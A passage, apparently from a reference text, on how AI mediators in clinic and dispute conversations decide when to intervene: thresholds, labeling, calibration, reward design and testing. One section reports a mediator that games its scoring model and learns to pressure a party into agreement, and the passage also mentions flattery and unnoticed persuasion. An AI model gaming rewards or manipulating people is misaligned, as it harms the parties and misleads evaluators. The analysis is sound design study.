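In a made-up scene, the researcher decides what is happening. The poster in Karlsruhe states that the children are fighting, so the robot can't be wrong about it. In Horvitz's terms, the probability *p* that they are fighting is 1, and speaking is better than silence if it does any good at all. If someone says the robot should step in, a designer learns that the benefit B is greater than zero but not how sure the robot should be before it speaks.

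To find out what people would accept, researchers would have to tell them about the mediator's errors when asking. They could ask a patient whether she would still want the mediator if it wrongly corrected her son three times for every two times it was right, which is roughly the error rate of Georgia Tech's detector for negativity. She might well change her mind. The Reddit users who volunteered to try ConvoWizard complained mainly about its false alarms, which they might not have thought of from a description of the tool.

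People are also calmer when they imagine an argument than when they are having one. Someone may sincerely say on a questionnaire that he would want a robot to tell him he was shouting, but not welcome it when it happens. During a real argument, one man called the robot Kip1 stupid and ignored it.

### Two people have to agree

Surveys usually report individual answers, but a mediator needs the consent of both parties. Suppose 70% of patients and 70% of their caregivers say they would accept an AI mediator. If the answers within each pair are unrelated, both people accept in 49% of pairs (0.7 × 0.7). The true share could be as high as 70%, if the two people in each pair always give the same answer, or as low as 40%, if no pair has two refusals. Where it falls in that range can't be determined from separate samples of patients and caregivers.

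Pairs who disagree about whether a mediator should step in may be the ones who most need help. A son who dominates his mother's appointments has more to lose from a mediator than one who rarely interrupts, so he is more likely to refuse it. If researchers interview the two together, she may just agree with him. They should question each person separately, link the answers by pair, and report in how many pairs both people said yes to the same kind of intervention.

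### Liking a mediator and benefiting from it

People can like an AI that makes serious mistakes. *Exploring the Feasibility and Acceptability of AI-Mediated Serious Illness Conversations* (2026) describes a voice agent that talked with 55 older emergency patients about their values and goals. Most completed the conversation and found it acceptable, and they felt about as heard and understood as they did with clinicians. But the agent sometimes made up statements about a diagnosis. Patients can't easily recognise a false diagnosis, so their ratings may not reflect these mistakes.

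*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) compared patients' and clinicians' opinions of an AI agent that helps patients prepare for appointments. Patients who used the agent felt readier and more satisfied than a control group, but how ready or satisfied they felt was not significantly associated with how clinicians graded the agent's side of the same conversations. The study concludes that an evaluation needs both groups, because clinicians can judge safety and quality while patients can say whether the tool helped them.

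Neither party's satisfaction is enough to show that a mediator acted well. The son may resent an interruption even though it gave his mother her only chance to describe how she sleeps. The workshop seller may be grateful to a mediator that helped her close the deal at $95,000, and annoyed with one that reminded her of the better offer when she was ready to go home.

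## How a threshold could be trained and tested

Horvitz's formula turns a probability into a decision. A language model can learn to estimate that probability from conversations with labels on the turns that warranted an intervention. Developers can get those labels from experts, the choices of human mediators, the parties or simulations, and the model learns the bias of whichever source they use.

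### Labels from experts and scripts

An expert can mark thousands of turns without bothering the parties, and may spot a danger that both missed, such as a wrong dose. But the marks depend on the expert's school of mediation. In the workshop sale, an evaluative mediator would probably mark the turn where the seller starts to accept $95,000, and a transformative one might mark nothing. Experts also judge from the outside. In Georgia Tech's argument about guns, the raters saw far more signs of trouble than the students reported.

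The simplest label is a single correct turn in each conversation for the mediator to step in. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 1,661 dialogues with this kind of label in *CC-MEDIATION*, using a script instead of an expert to set the turn. Two AI characters from different countries chat until, at a randomly chosen turn, an instruction makes one of them dismiss or attack cultural differences, and that turn is labeled correct.

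Lee and colleagues gave six older models ten-turn dialogues and asked at which turn a mediator should step in. The correct turn was always one from 3 to 8, so a random guess within that range would be right 16.7% of the time. The models scored between 11.3% and 35.8%. Most picked early turns whatever the characters said, and Claude 3.5 Haiku chose turn 3 in 82% of the dialogues. The researchers then trained three small models to decide live, after each turn, whether to speak or skip. These models chose the correct turn 92% to 98% of the time.

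One dialogue suggests what the trained models may have learned. Kelly, from the United States, wants to give a friend champagne, and Omar, from Mongolia, prefers a cashmere scarf that would make his parents proud. They disagree about the gift from turn 2 and about the importance of parents from turn 3. The script marks turn 8, where Omar says that the differences don't matter to him and suggests they "live and let live". Many people would take that as a peace offering. A model that chose turn 3 would be scored as wrong, but a human mediator might well agree with its choice.

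Omar's phrases also appear in the dataset's definition of denying cultural difference, so a model could score well by recognising stock phrases. Lee and colleagues argue against this because two of the three models scored 95% or more on kinds of scenario that were not in their training data, but those scenarios used the same recipe for the conflict turn. When the researchers withheld every dialogue involving China, Canada or Japan from training, accuracy on those dialogues fell to between 39% and 84%. Every dialogue in the dataset contains a conflict, so the models were never trained or tested on a conversation that needed no mediator.

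### Labels from human mediators

A developer could instead train a model to copy what human mediators did. Wei and colleagues collected their cases from 15 books, and books tend to include cases that went well or taught a lesson. The cases also record mediators' habits, good and bad. One strategy in the collection is deliberate vagueness, as when a mediator tells a Mr Wu that quarrels are normal for a young couple and there is no need to dwell on who is right. That may be sensible advice when the quarrel is about housework but dangerous when it involves violence, and a model trained by imitation has to learn the difference from the examples.

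A model can also learn responses smaller than an interruption from recordings of real conversations. In *Beyond Words*, Liao, Ouyang and colleagues (2025) used videos of two people talking to train a model to choose between silence, a short reaction and a full reply. A mediator has a similar choice between silence, a warning and an interruption. However, a model trained on ordinary appointments would also learn the bad manners common in them. If sons often answer for their mothers in the recordings, the model may treat this as normal.

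A record of what a mediator did doesn't show what would have happened if the mediator had kept quiet. A model trained on such records learns when mediators speak, which is not quite the same as when they should.

### Labels from the parties

The parties know things that no transcript contains, such as whether the patient was glad of her son's help. In the group-chat test by Wang and colleagues, a person typically found a message acceptable anywhere within a range of six turns. Two people's ideal turns matched only 41% of the time, but one person's ideal turn fell inside the other's acceptable range 76% of the time. When people saw each other's choices and could change their own, they kept their original ideal turn in 85% of the judgments they revisited. A range of turns therefore seems a better label than the single turn used in the cross-cultural dialogues.

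These judgments have weaknesses too. People imagine the message in a conversation that then carries on unchanged, but a real message would have changed what followed. They may also pay little attention to timing. In pilot studies for *Proactive Conversational Agents with Inner Thoughts* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), people struggled to judge an AI's timing in a casual chat and paid more attention to its style and content. In a dispute, each party also has an interest in the answer. The son may call every correction of his behaviour a false alarm, and his mother may agree with him to keep the peace.

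### Labels from simulated continuations

Simulation can directly compare speaking with staying silent. *Learning to Interrupt in Language-based Multi-agent Communication* (2026) does this for AI agents that talk to each other. It divides a speaker's message into chunks and treats the end of each chunk as a possible interruption point. From each point, it simulates the rest of the conversation and scores how well the agents did their task and how much communication they needed. A second model then learns from these scores whether to interrupt.

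A developer could do the same with simulated disputes and score the outcome in several ways. *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* asks its simulated parties whether they accept a settlement and how likely the dispute is to go to court. However, the labels would be unreliable if the simulated people behaved unrealistically or the score measured the outcome poorly.

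In the cross-cultural dialogues, Lee and colleagues scored each intervention by how far the characters moved towards accepting each other's culture. For one untrained model, interventions at the wrong turn averaged 0.99, while those at the right turn averaged 0.66, because when the model spoke early, the simulation carried on without ever inserting the conflict. A mediator trained on that score would learn to intervene before any conflict arose.

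Experts and simulations can label far more turns than the parties can, so a developer could train mostly on their labels and reserve the parties' own judgments for setting the threshold and checking the result.

### How a model learns to stay silent

A language model normally replies to every message it receives, so a model acting as a mediator needs a way to stay silent. *DiscussLLM* (Patel, Melvin and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways to do this. In one, a small separate classifier reads each turn and calls a large model only when it predicts that a message is needed. In the other, a single large model can produce a special "silence token" instead of a reply.

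The single model stayed silent on 96.6% of the turns that called for silence, and the classifier on 93.2%. Patel and colleagues called this measure "interruption accuracy", but a model that never spoke would score 100% on it, and they did not report how many warranted interventions each system missed. The classifier used about a fifth of the time and a thirtieth of the memory that the single model did, which matters for a device that has to follow a conversation live.

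A rating with a threshold is easier to adjust. After each message, the system that Liu and colleagues built generates several possible remarks and has a language model rate, from 1 to 5, the system's motivation to make each one. The system speaks if the highest-rated remark passes the threshold. A separate threshold applies when someone has just addressed another person by name. A mediator in the clinic would need a similar threshold for when the doctor asks the patient a question, because the next turn is then the patient's.

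Liu and colleagues set their thresholds by trial and error. To keep the AI taking part in the chat, they also multiply the rating of a remark it might make by 1.02 for each turn since it last spoke. After eight silent turns, a remark rated 3.5 rises to 3.5 × 1.02⁸, or about 4.10, which passes the stricter of the two thresholds they tried (4.09). That may suit a chatty companion, but a mediator shouldn't become more likely to interrupt just because nobody has needed it for a while.

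Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out responses and learns from a numerical reward, can teach either kind of system to accept more of one error in exchange for fewer of the other. In *When2Speak*, Nama, Mendi and colleagues (2026) first trained models to copy the correct choice between speaking and staying silent, using about 173,000 examples from invented group discussions. Two of the smallest models learned never to speak, because silence was correct about 87% of the time. The larger ones rarely interrupted wrongly but stayed silent about half the times they should have spoken.

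The researchers then gave one of the larger models a reward of 1 for each correct choice and −1 for each wrong one, with small bonuses and an extra penalty for false interruptions. After this training, the model missed 19% of warranted interventions, down from 52%, but interrupted 22.7% of the turns where it should have stayed silent, up from 4.4%. Out of every 1,000 turns in the test, the retrained model would make about 44 more correct interventions and 159 more false ones, so it is better only if a correct intervention does at least 3.7 times as much good as a false one does harm.

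### Putting the costs into training

A developer can build that ratio into the training itself. In ordinary training, a model that gives probability *p* to an intervention pays a penalty of −log *p* if the intervention was warranted and −log(1 − *p*) if it wasn't. Cost-weighted training multiplies the first penalty by B, the benefit of a warranted intervention, and the second by C, the harm of an unwarranted one. If a share *q* of similar turns really warrant an intervention, the average penalty is

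−B*q* log *p* − C(1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*)

and it is smallest when

*p* = B*q* / (B*q* + C(1 − *q*))

This output is above 0.5 exactly when *q* is above C / (B + C), which is Horvitz's threshold. With B = 4 and C = 1, as for the warning in the example with invented scores, a turn with a true probability of 0.20 gets an output of 0.5. A model trained this way can speak whenever its output is above 0.5.

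If errors are weighted by their harm during training, the model's output is no longer a probability. If a clinic later decides that false alarms are twice as harmful, someone has to retrain the model or undo the weighting. It is usually better to train the model to estimate the probability and account for harm when setting the threshold, because the people in the conversation can then change the threshold without changing the model.

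The mix of training examples can also set a threshold unintentionally. Nama and colleagues found that their model stopped speaking during reinforcement learning unless half of the examples in each batch called for speech. With this even mix, the model's false interruption rate was 21% with the plain reward of 1 or −1, before the researchers added the extra penalty. Raising the penalty from 0.25 to 1 didn't lower the rate. The even mix probably had more effect than the penalty on how readily the model spoke.

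### Calibration

A model's probability estimates are calibrated if they match how often things happen. For example, about 30% of the turns it gives a probability of 0.3 should warrant an intervention. A cutoff on a ten-point rating, such as the 7 in the jersey experiment, can't be used in Horvitz's formula until someone has calibrated the rating. Suppose a developer checks 200 turns that a model rated 8 and finds that 50 warranted an intervention. An 8 then means a probability of about 0.25, which is enough for a warning in the example but not for an interruption.

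Calibration has to use conversations like the ones the AI will mediate. Suppose a model trained on equal numbers of turns that do and don't warrant an intervention gives a turn a 0.9 probability of warranting one, or odds of 9 to 1. In a clinic where only one turn in 100 warrants an intervention, the starting odds are 1 to 99 instead of 1 to 1. Multiplying the model's odds by these starting odds gives 9 to 99, or a probability of about 0.08. The model's output would have to be about 0.96 before the true probability reached 0.20.

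Nama and colleagues similarly recommend repairing their own model by trying different cutoffs on conversations kept back from training. They had hoped to keep false interruptions to 10% or less, and they think a better cutoff is more likely to achieve this than further changes to the reward.

### When interventions are rarely warranted

Suppose a mediator attends 100 conversations of 40 turns each, and 40 of the 4,000 turns warrant an intervention. Its detector has a recall of 0.8, so it catches 32 of them. It also has a false-positive rate of 5%, so it raises false alarms on 198 of the other 3,960 turns. Only 32 of its 230 alarms are correct, a precision of 14%.

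That precision is too low even for a warning, which needs a probability of at least 0.20. With the earlier scores of 4 for a warranted warning and −1 for an unwarranted one, the 230 warnings total 128 − 198 = −70 points, while staying silent in all 100 conversations would score 0. At the same recall, the detector would have to cut its false-positive rate to 3.2% to reach 20% precision, and to about 1% to reach the 45% at which interrupting becomes better than warning. Even that may not be enough, because precision is an average over all alarms, and the weakest will be less reliable than the rest.

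The table applies the error rates of Nama and colleagues' models to the same 4,000 turns. The discussions in their study were about general-knowledge questions, so the error rates in a clinic could be quite different.

| Detector | Recall | False-positive rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 80% | 5% | 32 | 198 | 14% |
| Trained on examples | 47.9% | 4.4% | 19 | 174 | 10% |
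| After reinforcement learning | 81.4% | 22.7% | 33 | 899 | 4% |

On their own test, where about 13% of turns called for speech, the same two models would have a precision of roughly 62% and 35%. Their precision is lower in the table only because far fewer turns there call for speech.

### Why rewarding agreement can teach pressure

Reinforcement learning trains a mediator to increase whatever score the developer chooses. Suppose the mediator in the workshop sale earns 1 point for a deal and 0 for an impasse. If it reminds the seller of her $100,000 offer, she signs with the second buyer 20% of the time. If it offers her two ways to complete the $95,000 sale, she signs 90% of the time. (These percentages are invented.) The mediator averages 0.2 points for the reminder and 0.9 for the packages, so it learns to put pressure on her by offering packages, even though nobody told it to.

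Reinforcement learning raised the success rate of Wei and colleagues' mediator from 77% to 91%, but the average shift in the parties' attitudes was almost the same, at 0.99 steps compared with 0.97 before. The researchers attribute the mediator's short-cut resolutions to it exploiting the model that scored it. Simulated parties make this easier if they give in more readily than people do.

A safer reward would give no points for agreement itself. It could give points when both parties end up at least as well off as if they had walked away, whether or not they sign, and deduct points when a party signs without knowing a fact the mediator was free to mention. The mediator would then score higher by reminding the seller. To train on this reward, the developer must know each side's fallback, which is usually possible only in simulated disputes.

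Replacing agreement with satisfaction would only change the problem, because a mediator can raise satisfaction by flattering people.

### A proposed test

The test below is this reference's own proposal, not an established method. It is meant to show whether a mediator's interventions do more good than silence for both parties, in the setting where people will use the mediator.

The conversations should include disputes that resolve unaided and conversations with no dispute at all, in about the proportions the mediator will meet. A test made up only of failing disputes gives a mediator little chance to show restraint, and the most talkative models in *SoCRATES* scored well on timeliness without helping the parties more. Most of the clinic appointments should be ones in which the son speaks only when his mother or the doctor wants him to. Testers should report false alarms per conversation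 as well as per turn, since a 5% per-turn false-positive rate means about two false alarms in a 40-turn appointment.

To measure the effect of an intervention, testers need to compare conversations with and without it. With simulated parties, they can copy the conversation just before the mediator speaks, then continue it 20 times with the message and 20 times without. Real people can't repeat a conversation, so in live tests a computer would deliver a random half of the messages and withhold the rest, much as the ConvoWizard experiment on Reddit switched its warnings on and off.

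The testers should also deliver some messages that fall just below the threshold. If the threshold is right, these messages will do slightly less good than silence, while those just above it will do slightly more. If the messages below the threshold still help, it is too high. Delivering them also lets testers measure the harm of a false alarm, which most of the robot and language-model experiments left out. Testers should not randomly withhold warnings about serious danger, so those cases should be tested in simulations or with actors.

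Swapping the roles can reveal favouritism. In the workshop sale, the seller is about to accept $5,000 less than another buyer has offered. With the roles swapped, a buyer is about to pay $5,000 more than another seller is asking. A fair mediator should warn both equally often. The testers should also swap the parties' names, sexes and accents, and the order in which they speak, none of which should affect the result. Swapping the patient and her son is harder to judge, because a mediator may have good reason to protect her turn to describe her own sleep more firmly than his turn to describe it for her. The testers therefore have to decide beforehand which differences they will accept.

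Testers should count serious missed cases separately. A mediator that catches 95 small interruptions and misses five wrong doses has a recall of 95%, but no clinic should accept it. Because serious cases are rare, testers will have to stage many of them. If a mediator misses none in 60 independent trials, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 5%. Even for ordinary cases, catching 32 out of 40 is compatible with a true recall of about 65% to 90%.

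Each party should then judge the mediator in private, on the same day and again some weeks later. The seller may be pleased on the day of the sale and regret it a month later, or the reverse. The interviewer should ask about moments when the mediator stayed silent as well as when it spoke. In the clinic case, the interviewer can also ask at the later interview whether the son has since been more or less willing to let his mother speak, and whether she has felt able to disagree with him. The results should include the number of pairs in which both people were satisfied, since an average may not reveal that the mediator always pleases the stronger party.

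Finally, the testers should check whether each party could refuse the mediator's help or switch it off, and whether they felt free to. In *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her* (Johnson, Huang and colleagues, 2026), 18 pairs held video discussions with an AI that could join in by voice. In one version the AI appeared at the virtual table and could speak at any time, in another the pair had to invite it in, and in a third each person could consult it only in a private room. People felt social pressure to engage with the AI when it was present in the shared space, so an off switch alone is not enough. The testers could ask each person afterwards whether they ever wanted the mediator to stop, then check the recording to see whether they told it to, how soon it stopped and how the other person reacted.

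### When the parties set the threshold

The formula doesn't specify who should choose its inputs, but the parties are obvious candidates. Most people couldn't say whether they want a threshold of 0.2 or 0.4, but they can say how many unnecessary interventions they would tolerate to get one useful one. If the answer is *k*, the threshold is 1 / (1 + *k*). A patient who would tolerate four has a threshold of 0.20, and a son who would tolerate only one for every two useful interventions (*k* = 0.5) has a threshold of about 0.67.

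People may want different settings at different times. *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI* (2026) describes an assistant, SpotMe, whose users could let it help directly, make it ask first, or keep it silent. One participant wanted direct help with unfamiliar topics but wanted to be asked first when they felt confident. Users could also review the interventions SpotMe had withheld. A mediator could similarly stay silent for the first few sessions and record when it would have spoken. The parties could then mark those moments, which would give the developer labels from real conversations and give the parties some idea of what they were agreeing to, though not of how the interruptions would feel.

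SpotMe serves one user, but a mediator serves two people, who may prefer different settings. Liu and colleagues tested talkative, moderate and reserved versions of their AI with six pairs of people. Of the 12 participants, six preferred the moderate version, four the talkative one and two the reserved one. These totals don't show how often two people would choose the same setting, because they could have come from six pairs that all agreed or six that all disagreed.

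Averaging the two thresholds gives each person a reason to exaggerate. If the patient chooses 0.2 and her son honestly prefers 0.6, the average is 0.4. If he claims to want 1.0, the average becomes 0.6, which is what he wanted. Using the higher threshold protects both people from unwanted interruptions, but it lets the son keep the mediator from stepping in when his mother needs it. Using the lower one lets either person impose frequent interruptions on the other.

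A better rule is to let each person's setting govern the help that person receives. The workshop seller could ask for private reminders at a threshold of 0.1 and the buyer could refuse them, provided that both knew such reminders were possible and could have them on the same terms. Private help still carries risks. In Johnson and colleagues' experiment, some people who consulted the AI in a separate room used it to strengthen their own side, and people did not notice its persuasion when it seemed to confirm what they already thought. In private, the mediator should therefore stick to facts and questions and not help either party build a case.

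Spoken interventions affect both people, so the mediator could use the higher of their two thresholds. The exceptions would be a short list of interventions that both accepted at the start and neither can cancel alone, such as repeating the doctor's question to the patient. Either person could still end the mediation by leaving. If they can't agree on a list, the mediator should not interrupt aloud, and the doctor should know this so that someone else can watch for the patient's turn.

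Liu and colleagues suggest that an AI could learn its thresholds from users' feedback. If a mediator pooled feedback from two people, the one who complained more would influence the thresholds more. For example, if the son dismisses every message from the mediator and his mother says nothing, the mediator will learn to leave him alone. Each person's feedback should therefore change only that person's threshold, and the mediator should privately ask the quieter person whether their threshold still suits them.
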